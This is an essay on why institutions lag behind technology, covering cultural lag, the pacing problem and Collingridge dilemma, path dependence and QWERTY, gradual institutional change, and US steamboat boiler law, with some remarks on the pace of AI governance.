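# Institutions Built for Earlier Technologies: Why They Lag and What That Means for Governing Advanced AI

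## What it means for institutions to lag behind technology

Lawmakers usually write rules around the technology of their day, and the rules often stay in force after people have moved on to something else. Until 28 June 2024, for example, Japan required car recyclers to keep certain records on floppy disks or similar media. Gulf Today's *Japan declares victory in effort to end government use of floppy disks* (2024) puts the disks' heyday two decades earlier. The recycling rule was the last such requirement, and the Digital Agency's *Scrapping of Regulations Governing the Use of Floppy Disks* notes that the government had already abolished 1,033 others. Similar rules had applied to mines, oil companies, liquor shops and shopping centres, according to the Bangkok Post's *Japan finally phases out floppy disks*.

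An institution here means a lasting set of rules and the bodies that make and enforce them, such as a statute and the agency that administers it. A technological regime is the dominant technology of a period and the ways of doing business built around it, which rule-makers take for granted. In Japan, the regime was paper forms and disks handed over a counter. Institutional lag is the time between a change in technology and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. A weak or mistaken response does not end the lag. During a lag, an existing rule may be obsolete, or a new activity may have no rule at all.

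### Ogburn and workmen's compensation

The American sociologist William Ogburn called this idea cultural lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material culture. He argued that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which the old arrangements fit badly. He thought people might sometimes adapt in advance, but only with a great deal of planning and prediction.

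His worked example was injury at work. When most production was on farms or by hand, accidents were few and the common law of negligence handled them fairly well. Courts decided who was at fault and made that person pay. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and from around 1840 employers developed defences that made them very hard to sue. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk on taking the job, had also been careless, or had been injured because of a fellow worker's mistake. Workmen's compensation paid injured workers almost automatically, according to the nature of the injury, without requiring proof of fault. Germany had such a system in 1884. No American state had a general one in force before 1910, but 22 did by 1915 and 40 did by 1920.

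Ogburn needed a start date and an end date to measure the delay. He put the end at about 1915, when compensation laws were spreading fast through the industrial states. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents. He took the 3.5 million men the 1870 census counted in industry, transport and trade and applied a death rate from about 1913, roughly one per thousand a year. That gave an estimate of 3,500 deaths in 1870, and about 100,000 injuries that disabled someone for four weeks or more. He thought that even at half those rates, the country already had reason to adopt compensation. He therefore placed the start between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

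That figure is less certain than it looks. The accident numbers are estimates projected back from later data, as Ogburn acknowledged, and the starting date depends on a judgement about when the country ought to have acted. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that Ogburn's scheme disguised such judgements as statements about a sequence in time. The objection is fair, but it weakens this example less than most because Germany provides an independent comparison. Measured from the German date of 1884, the American delay is still about thirty years.

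Germany's date also shows that a remedy was already known. Ogburn attributed the delay to obstacles to adopting it. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and although workers suffered the injuries, society as a whole, including the people who would pay compensation, had to make the law. Several states tried half-measures. New York reformed its liability law, but insurers there afterward paid for only about one in eight reported injuries. Courts also struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

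### The stages of a lag

Splitting a lag into stages, each with dates a reader can look up, makes cases easier to compare. It also shows where the delay occurred, which a single figure such as fifty years does not.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The technology, or its use, changes | Someone puts the problem to a body able to act |
| Deciding | That body has the problem before it | It adopts a binding response |
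| Putting into effect | The body adopts the response | The response reaches the people it is for |
| Ageing | The new rule starts to work | Technology has moved so far that the rule no longer fits |

In Japan, business leaders complained about the disk rules to a government commission in November 2021. The digital minister, Taro Kono, declared his "war on floppy disks" in 2022, according to the Bangkok Post, and the government abolished the last rule in June 2024. Deciding and putting the decision into effect took two years and seven months, out of a lag of very roughly two decades. Nearly all the rest was spent on noticing. Officials almost certainly knew that floppy disks were outdated, but the Digital Agency explains that attempts to abolish the rules had no momentum because people widely accepted paper and in-person procedures. The recycling rule took longest because officials were slow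 to recognise that it needed a legal revision, and then had to take public comments and amend a ministerial ordinance. In Ogburn's case, by contrast, most of the time after 1884 was spent on deciding.

Economists have long divided policy delays into similar stages. Milton Friedman argued against constantly changing taxes, spending and the money supply to steady the economy, citing delays in recognising a problem, deciding what to do and seeing the decision take effect, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation. Rules about technology also go through a stage of ageing, because the technology keeps changing after they take effect. Ogburn expected continual technical change to create new lags as old ones disappeared, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*.

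A law can become outdated within a decade. In 1990 the US Congress gave states that missed the national ozone standard a graded series of duties, with the grades based on the standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the duties stopped making sense. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes the episode as an example of lawmaking that assumes a static world.

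A recent scheme for AI cuts up the delay differently. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about AI that acts through a physical body, such as a warehouse robot, and distinguishes three lags:

- Observational lag runs until the spread of the robots, and their effects on particular tasks, become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to the start of a substantive response.
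- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the workers or regions affected.

Liu uses "institutional lag" more narrowly than the definition above, which is closer to what the article calls "governance lag" as a whole. Observational lag corresponds closely to noticing, and Liu shows why noticing can be slow even when governments collect plenty of statistics. If robots take over the carrying in a warehouse but every worker keeps a job picking and packing, the employment figures do not change. Institutional lag resembles deciding but can end sooner, since Liu counts the opening of a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, though not public statements or preliminary consultations. Distributive lag covers part of putting into effect, but it is measured from the onset of harm and so overlaps with the earlier stages.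 Liu's scheme has no equivalent of ageing, but it adds a check on coverage that the four stages lack, since a regulator may respond promptly to every deployment it sees while seeing only a small share of them. Liu has not yet applied these measures and concedes that data on general-purpose robots in use remain limited.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the pacing problem. Marchant and colleagues, who gave the best-known account of it, describe both a habit of legislating for a static world and legal institutions that have themselves slowed down. Legislatures take up few issues in a session, often only after a crisis. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and lawsuits run for years. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct towards its competitors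 in 2001, the conduct was six years old, which the judges remarked seemed an eternity in the computer industry. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Researchers soon learned that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. The evidence for a general slowdown is largely cases like these and expert opinion, and scholars dispute how much American rule-making has slowed.

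David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because firms and users organise themselves around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. An arrangement also grows more attractive as more people invest in it, which economists call increasing returns.

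Writers often conflate the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, and *The Moral Check* (2026) treats regulatory lag as an instance of the dilemma. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the pacing problem as a choice between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and says that the pacing problem compounds the dilemma.

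It seems right to keep the pacing problem and the dilemma apart, because the first concerns speed and the second concerns knowledge. A parliament that could pass any law in a day would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know what to write about a technology whose effects nobody had seen. In the 1960s, when the US military was paying for research on computer networks, even the fastest legislature could not have written sensible rules for today's internet. If everyone knew a technology's effects from the start, the dilemma would vanish, but a slow parliament would still be late, much as Congress was with food additives. Friedman made the same distinction in economic policy. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes him listing the limits of prediction separately from the delays in correcting course.

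The remedies differ too. Faster procedures help with pacing but do little about ignorance. To deal with ignorance, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. Genus and Stirling find that writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he never claimed the dilemma was insurmountable. Early knowledge is also not always scarce, since a new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues from forty years of environmental regulation. Car exhaust is an example, and regulation did catch up with it after millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

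### Monthly gains and laws that take years

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes both difficulties. According to the report, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules, for instance, require extra precautions for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make these training thresholds less effective even before the rules fully apply.

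Bengio and colleagues treat the knowledge problem separately and call it an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, though they put more weight on the danger of entrenching the wrong rule.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the comparison of speeds for international rules, setting negotiations that take years against AI systems that change monthly or even weekly. Such comparisons are easy to over-read. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the difficulty in symbols. Let $\tau_{AI}$ be the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{response}$ the time needed to assess such a change and implement an adequate response. The complaint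 about speed is that

$$\tau_{AI} < \tau_{response}$$

A widening gap is a further claim, that capability is growing faster than control:

$$\frac{dC_{AI}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{control}}{dt}$$

Technology can change faster than institutions without changing more than their rules can handle. Testing whether it has done so requires a defensible measure of both the amount of change and the amount the rules can handle. Suppose important changes arrive every month and a law takes three years. Thirty-six changes will come before the law does. If each is small, or the law leaves a generous margin, the law may still work when it arrives. But one large change in the second month could make it useless.

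### When waiting is worth it

A lag can also be the better choice. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates for a new technology risk writing early assumptions into law and preventing experiments. Andrew Askland, introducing the volume by Marchant and colleagues, considers a moderate version of this view, in which lawmakers would protect research subjects and control dangerous materials from the outset but otherwise leave a technology alone until it was nearly ready for use. He is not persuaded, because lawmakers will find a technology easier to master if they follow it from early on, and once a design is locked in, they may be unable to prescribe a better one even when everybody can see that one exists.

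Who is right depends on how much people learn during the delay and how much harm it does. A year's delay is justified if the knowledge gained improves the eventual rule enough to outweigh the harm done in that year and any added difficulty of changing a technology on which more people now depend. Japan's disk rules fail this test, though they did little harm, since it is hard to see what anyone learned by keeping them. The American delay over workmen's compensation fails it badly. A state that held back in the 1880s could watch how the German system worked. By 1900 Britain, France, Italy and others had laws as well, so there was much less left to learn, and Ogburn's death rate implies that accidents were killing around 10,000 American men a year. Car exhaust is a more favourable case, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts late regulation that catches up as a success only if the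 environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

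## Why outdated institutions persist: path dependence

Japan's disk rules survived because removing them took effort and hardly anyone pressed for it. Many outdated rules have stronger support because people build businesses, skills and further rules around them, which makes them harder to change every year. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Its usual source is increasing returns. Page (2006) remarks in *Path Dependence* that the term now covers almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. Economists developed the idea to explain technologies before political scientists applied it to laws and agencies.

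### Two competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur built the standard model. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, has people arrive one after another and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In one version, technology B starts out worse than technology A but improves faster. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces the payoffs, and these are some of them:

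| People who have already adopted the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person can get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. After ten people have done the same, A's payoff rises to 11, while B's stays at 4 because nobody has tried it. The gap widens as more people choose A. After ninety adoptions of A, the next person gets 19, but would have got 31 from B if the first ninety had chosen B. If each payoff holds for ten people in a row, the first hundred people earn 1,450 in total from A and could have earned 1,750 from B, even though each of them chose the higher payoff available at the time. The subsidy needed to persuade the next person to try B also grows, from just over 6 at the start to more than 15 after ninety adoptions of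 A.

In this example A wins whatever order people arrive in, but in another version chance decides. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, supposes two equally large groups, one with a natural preference for A and the other for B, who arrive in an order that no observer can predict. At first the lead shifts back and forth at random. With the payoffs that Puffert gives for this version, once one technology leads by more than twenty adoptions, everyone afterwards chooses it, because even people who would prefer the other now do better with the leader. Someone who knew every preference and every payoff still could not predict which technology would win. The result depends on increasing returns. If each technology became more expensive as it spread, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have used the best dam sites, people would switch away from the leader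 and the two would share the market.

Arthur thought that real-world lock-in most often starts with a sensible choice. People adopt the technology that best suits the conditions of the time. Conditions then change, but by then users and equipment have adapted to that technology, and better alternatives cannot get started. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This account describes outdated rules better than the table does, because a rule may be the best available when lawmakers write it and become a bad one only because the technology has changed.

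### How often is lock-in harmful?

The people in the table are remarkably short-sighted, which is the main objection Liebowitz and Margolis raised in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). People who know the payoffs, and know that a hundred others will follow, have a reason to choose B, or at least to wait. If somebody owns B, for instance through a patent, they can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. On the table's figures, B's owner could spend up to 1,750 on this and A's owner only 1,450. (The article gives 2,090 for B, which does not follow from the table.) If nobody knows that B would turn out better, choosing A is bad luck, because nobody could have chosen better with what they knew.

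Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past constrains the present and that people often regret old choices. But they say no one has documented a market that stayed with an inferior product when someone knew of a better one and could have moved people to it at a cost below the benefit.

The typewriter keyboard was supposed to be the example of path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that its inventor arranged the letters to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. Only about 5,000 such machines existed at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon removed the mechanical reason for the layout. But when touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on this keyboard. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists more reason to learn the same layout. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys was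 not, so rival manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. To show that it was the wrong choice, David relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which had reportedly found that retraining typists on a keyboard designed by August Dvorak recovered its cost within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy's report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard gained 75 per cent in speed, and eighteen given further training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this removed almost half of QWERTY's measured gain. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving in the Navy as its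 leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself. A more careful government test in the 1950s favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard, and then improved more slowly than a matched group who continued on QWERTY.

The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that markets make and keep expensive mistakes, but better evidence that history matters. Puffert judges that Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the cost of switching but never answered David's account of how QWERTY won, which depended on who taught touch typing. He also cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the layout was a highly efficient answer to the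 needs and technical problems of its original setting. That counts against calling it an accident, but a layout that suited early typewriters very well may suit computers less well.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments on whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But choosing a product in a laboratory seems very different from getting a parliament to repeal a statute. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that the sceptics' classification was of limited use for studying history. That seems right, because asking whether anyone could have corrected a mistake with reasonable effort and expense helps a government decide whether to step in, but does not explain why two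 countries with the same technology ended up with different arrangements.

Regulation helped keep British railways carrying coal in small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that replacing them with large wagons owned by the railways would have saved about 56 per cent of operating costs and given society a return of about 24 per cent. The railways could not collect that return, because most of the savings would come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone. Nineteenth-century rules meant to protect wagon owners also made the railways carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Replacement followed quickly once the government had nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

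Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few such customers. Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules earlier, so a sceptic can still say that nobody has proved the delay avoidable. But part of the cost of replacing the wagons came from rules that Parliament could have changed.

### Why institutions are harder to replace than products

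The economic historian Douglass North argued in 1990 that the sources of increasing returns Arthur had found in technology also operate in institutions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, took up the argument for political science. There are four of these sources:

- Set-up costs. A new law needs drafting, and often an agency with staff, forms and computer systems. Once a state has paid for these, carrying on is much cheaper than starting again.
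- Learning. Inspectors, lawyers and firms get better at working with a rule the longer they use it, and courts settle what its unclear words mean. A replacement throws much of this knowledge away.
- Coordination. Other laws, contracts and technical standards refer to the rule, so it becomes more useful as more of them do, and harder to remove.
- Expectations. Firms invest on the assumption that a rule will stay, and then have a reason to make sure that it does.

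North emphasized that institutions support one another. Railway gauges show how such interdependence can preserve a standard after all the original parts are gone. Puffert points out that none of the track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains. A legislature that rewrites one statute at a time has a similar problem, because the new statute must work with the existing tax code, courts and agencies. People also adapt to the institutions they have. North observed that if a country's institutions reward piracy, its people will invest in becoming good pirates. He used this to explain why poor countries do not simply copy the institutions of rich ones.

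The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a better regulator, subsidise its first users and profit later. Pierson adds that politicians have shorter time horizons than investors, and that politics is so complicated that people often cannot tell which rule caused which result. Competition also does less to remove bad arrangements, because a better law usually needs the agreement of people who like the present one, whereas a firm can sell a better product without its rivals' consent.

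Political scientists call a place where somebody can stop a change a veto point. In the United States these include both houses of Congress, the president and the courts. Suppose a reform needs the consent of four bodies, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The reform then succeeds only about 41 per cent of the time ($0.8^4$), while the existing rule stays in force without anyone having to approve it again.

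People who gain from a rule can use those gains to defend it. A firm whose licence keeps out competitors can spend part of the extra profit on lobbying to keep the licence. Its customers may lose more in total, but each loses too little to make organising worthwhile. *Law Proofing the Future* applies this reasoning to technology and predicts that big technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. It also warns that rules written too early may lock in early designs and entrench the firms already in the market. It recommends relying on general law about fraud, contracts and injury, which predates the technology and seldom needs rewriting. This is good advice where a new technology does harm in a familiar way and general law provides a workable remedy. But general law can also fail, as the law of negligence did for injured factory workers.

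People sometimes deliberately make an institution hard to change. Liebowitz and Margolis mention that the parties to a political bargain may make it hard to alter so that nobody can back out. A worker who pays into a pension for forty years needs some assurance that the terms will hold. The difficulty of changing a law therefore does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

### Change without repeal

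Old rules seldom stay exactly the same. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguished four ways institutions change slowly. They expected the type of change to depend on how easily opponents can block formal change and how much discretion officials have in applying the existing rule.

| Kind of change | What happens | Where Mahoney and Thelen expect it |
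|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Weak vetoes, little discretion |
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules on top of the old | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while the world changes, so its effect changes | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Conversion | People put an existing rule or body to a new purpose | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

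Workmen's compensation displaced the law of negligence for most injuries at work. Congress layered new rules onto old ones in 1935, when it added trucks to railway regulation. Bank safeguards drifted when savers moved their money into money-market funds. The Environmental Protection Agency converted the Clean Air Act, a 1970 law aimed at smog and soot, by using it to limit carbon dioxide from cars from 2010 onwards. These categories overlap, since putting trucks under a railway regulator adds a layer of law and also gives the regulator a new purpose.

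Jacob Hacker, another political scientist, did the most to develop the idea of drift, in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. The country's main welfare programmes had largely survived efforts to cut them, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced because they had not kept up with changes in jobs and families. Opponents could therefore weaken a programme by blocking updates to it, even if they lacked the votes to repeal it. For example, Congress set the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 and then left it unchanged for more than fifteen years, while inflation cut its purchasing power by nearly a third.

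Hacker disagreed with the table on one point. He expected drift where a rule is hard to amend and the people applying it have *little* room to reinterpret it, because with more room somebody would convert the rule to new uses. Mahoney and Thelen reasoned that officials with discretion can let a rule drift by neglecting it. Both happen, but Hacker's account seems the better guide to rules about technology. An official cannot read "floppy disk" to mean an upload, or read one threshold of computing power as another, but can stretch a ban on "unfair" practices to cover practices nobody had thought of. In a joint chapter published in 2015, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen likewise linked drift to precise rules and conversion to ambiguous ones.

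### Critical junctures and technological surges

The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined critical junctures in 2007 as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Pierson uses a standard example from probability to show why these periods come early. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red and one black ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The final mix could be almost anything, but the first few draws largely determine it, because each draw changes the mix less as the urn fills. The first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either a third or two-thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw moves the share by less than one percentage point.

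In politics, unlike in the urn, a war or a depression can reopen questions that had seemed settled. It is easy to identify such junctures in hindsight from the large changes that followed, so a convincing case has to show that people at the time could realistically have chosen otherwise. The railway gauge passes this test because, according to Puffert, the engineers competing with George Stephenson for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson built the line, which opened in 1830, to the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that he knew from a mining tramway, and many later railways took the line as their model.

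Carlota Perez, an economist of technology, offers a theory of when outdated institutions get rebuilt. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identified five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting about half a century. In her account, investors first pour money into the new technology while institutions still suit the old one, creating a bubble that bursts. The crash and the hardship after it weaken the financiers and give governments the support they need to rebuild institutions around the new technology, whose benefits then spread widely. Her clearest example is mass production, where the boom of the 1920s and the crash of 1929 led to decades of new financial regulation and welfare states.

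Perez's theory rests on only five cases, which she dated after the event, and it gives no firm rule for deciding which technological age an institution was responding to. In her chronology, the age of steel and electricity began in 1875 and reached its crash in the 1890s. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 fits the theory if it was a late response to steam power, but contradicts it if it was a response to steel and electricity, because it came before that age's crash.

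More recent events also fit Perez's theory poorly. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 led to an American law on company accounts, but not to institutional reform on the scale of the 1930s. Perez later treated that collapse and the financial crisis of 2008 as two parts of a single turning point, but the theory is very hard to test if a turning point can be extended until reform arrives. The more modest claim that crashes often weaken the people who had been blocking reform still stands. Crashes do not ensure that anyone uses the opportunity well, and Perez herself held that the outcome depends on politics.

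### When reform does not seem worth the cost

Perez's theory assumes that each technology stays dominant for decades, so that rebuilt institutions have time to repay the effort. A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows what happens when it does not. Suppose new rules would do 10 units more good each year than the old ones, and that introducing them would cost 40, counting the drafting, the lawsuits and the retraining. If they last $T$ years, the net gain is

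$$10T - 40$$

The new rules are therefore worth adopting only if they last more than four years. If technology makes them obsolete in two, they yield 20, cost 40 and leave everyone 20 worse off. A legislature that calculates this correctly will keep the old rules, even if every member agrees that those rules fit badly. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the general condition that switching is worthwhile only if the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Discounting therefore makes reform harder to justify. At 5 per cent a year, four years of gains are worth about 35 today, so the new rules would have to last five years.

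On these figures the legislature is right to refuse. Ten reforms over twenty years, each useful for two years, would cost 400 and produce benefits of 200. As Liebowitz and Margolis's point implies for law, an arrangement can be worse than the alternative and still not worth changing. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The cost of 40 is partly a result of earlier rules, as it was with the coal wagons, and if lawmakers could reduce it to 15, even a rule that was useful for only two years would be worth adopting. New rules may also keep some of their value after the technology changes. If they still produced 5 units a year more benefit than the old ones from the third year on, they would break even by the end of the sixth year.

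The annual loss from keeping the old rules may also grow. Suppose it starts at 10 and rises by 10 with each new generation of technology. By the third generation, replacing the rules gains 30 a year, or 60 over two years, which exceeds the cost of 40. We would then expect long periods without reform, followed by a large and expensive effort to catch up. But these sums combine everyone's gains and costs, and a reform that is worthwhile overall can still fail if the people who would pay the 40 can veto it.

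## Steamboat boilers and the first federal safety law, 1816–1860

The US Congress took 28 years to pass a steamboat safety law that worked, even though steamboat owners had no formal veto. It first considered a bill on exploding boilers in 1824, then passed a weak act in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. These were the first federal safety rules for a private industry. Their effects are unusually easy to judge because economists have since worked out how many boilers exploded each year and how far people travelled.

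### What people knew about explosions

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure steam. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the standard engine as crude but well suited to a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics. Its steam came from a row of up to seven iron boilers, each about 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick.

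Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning so they could leave sooner, the water level fell, and the fire heated bare metal until it weakened. Engineers, some of whom had served apprenticeships of only three months, knew that low water and explosions went together but did not understand why.

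The first deadly steamboat explosion came in June 1816, on the Washington near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and the House of Representatives considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill lapsed. About 60 people died on the Helen McGregor near Memphis in 1830. Two years later a House committee drafted a bill that would have made engineers keep the pump running at stops. But according to Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, the committee doubted that Congress knew enough to say how to build a steamboat, and it did not champion its own bill. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed their own laws, but these had little effect because most boats crossed state lines. A federal judge later refused to apply Louisiana's law to a boat travelling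 from New Orleans to Pittsburgh through the waters of ten states.

The Treasury did pay for research into why boilers exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for science and the mechanical arts, tested the competing theories, in some cases by blowing up boilers in a quarry. Its proposed budget was $1,500, and historians generally consider this the first federal research grant. The committee disproved the theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Another theory was that water injected into very hot steam flashed into vapour and burst the boiler, but the committee found that the more water it added, the further the pressure fell. It also found that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. A weak boiler could therefore fail at a pressure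 its engineer thought normal, which was a good reason to test its strength beforehand.

Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who led the work, offered Congress a twenty-section draft bill that set a minimum thickness for boiler plate and required a test at three times the normal working pressure. France had regulated boilers since 1823, and the Institute's journal had printed the French rules in English. Ignorance, the difficulty Collingridge described, is therefore a fair excuse for Congress's delay up to 1836 but hardly for its delay afterward.

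The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, at President Van Buren's urging. On 25 April the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, and the House then acted too. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, while the New England Historical Society gives 160 out of an estimated 300 passengers. The resulting law left out nearly all the Franklin Institute's technical advice.

### Why the 1838 Act failed

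In July 1838 Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspector when an owner applied, and the owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection. The inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Congress set no criteria for fitness and required no pressure test. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

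In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, reported to the Senate on what had gone wrong. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Because boats passed through many districts, a captain could choose the most lenient inspector in any of them, and inspectors who wanted the $5 fee had a reason to be lenient. Hardly anyone was competent to judge both a hull and a boiler, though Congress had assumed one person could.

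Congress had also relied on criminal penalties and lawsuits to make steamboats safer. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and an owner sued over a boiler explosion had to prove that nobody had been negligent. But Mashaw reports only 18 federal prosecutions in the Act's first decade. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted escaped all or part of the penalty. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for simple carelessness. Passengers seldom sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

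Some of the few specific technical rules may have made matters worse. Crews had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. This lowered the pressure, but the escaping steam used up water that the idle pump could not replace. The commissioner also reported that opening the valve by hand might sometimes set off an explosion. Another rule required owners to replace hemp steering ropes with iron rods or chains, which would not burn. This made the boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

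### The 1852 design

Edmund Burke recommended licensing engineers, but otherwise preferred heavier liability and stricter insurers to more federal rules. Congress instead chose a permanent inspectorate. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law passed. That toll looks high even for the whole country, since figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. Later in the decade, newspapers reported nearly twice as many steamboat deaths as inspectors did.

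| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act, for passenger steamers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspector | A district judge, when an owner applied | The judge, the customs collector and a supervising inspector, with the Treasury's approval |
| How the inspector earned money | $5 from the owner for each inspection | An annual salary |
| Pressure test | None | Every year, at 1.5 times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
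| Highest working pressure | No limit | 110 pounds per square inch |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilful ones | Inspectors licensed them for a year at a time and could revoke the licence |
| Who could make new rules | Congress | A board of nine supervising inspectors |

In a hydrostatic test, inspectors fill a boiler with cold water and pump in more until it reaches the test pressure. Water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler usually leaks or cracks instead of exploding. The U.S. Congress capped the test for high-pressure boilers at 165 pounds per square inch, which gave the working limit of 110. Mashaw points out that this test was only half as severe as the one the Franklin Institute had recommended, and that the change had no apparent scientific reason. Congress also required a water supply that kept working when the boat stopped, which directly addressed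 the cause of the dockside explosions.

Owners still paid for inspections, at $20 to $35 a year depending on the boat's size. (Langlois and colleagues write that the government paid.) But the money now went to the Treasury, and an inspector earned the same salary whether a boat passed or failed. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs ordered in another unless the boat's condition had changed.

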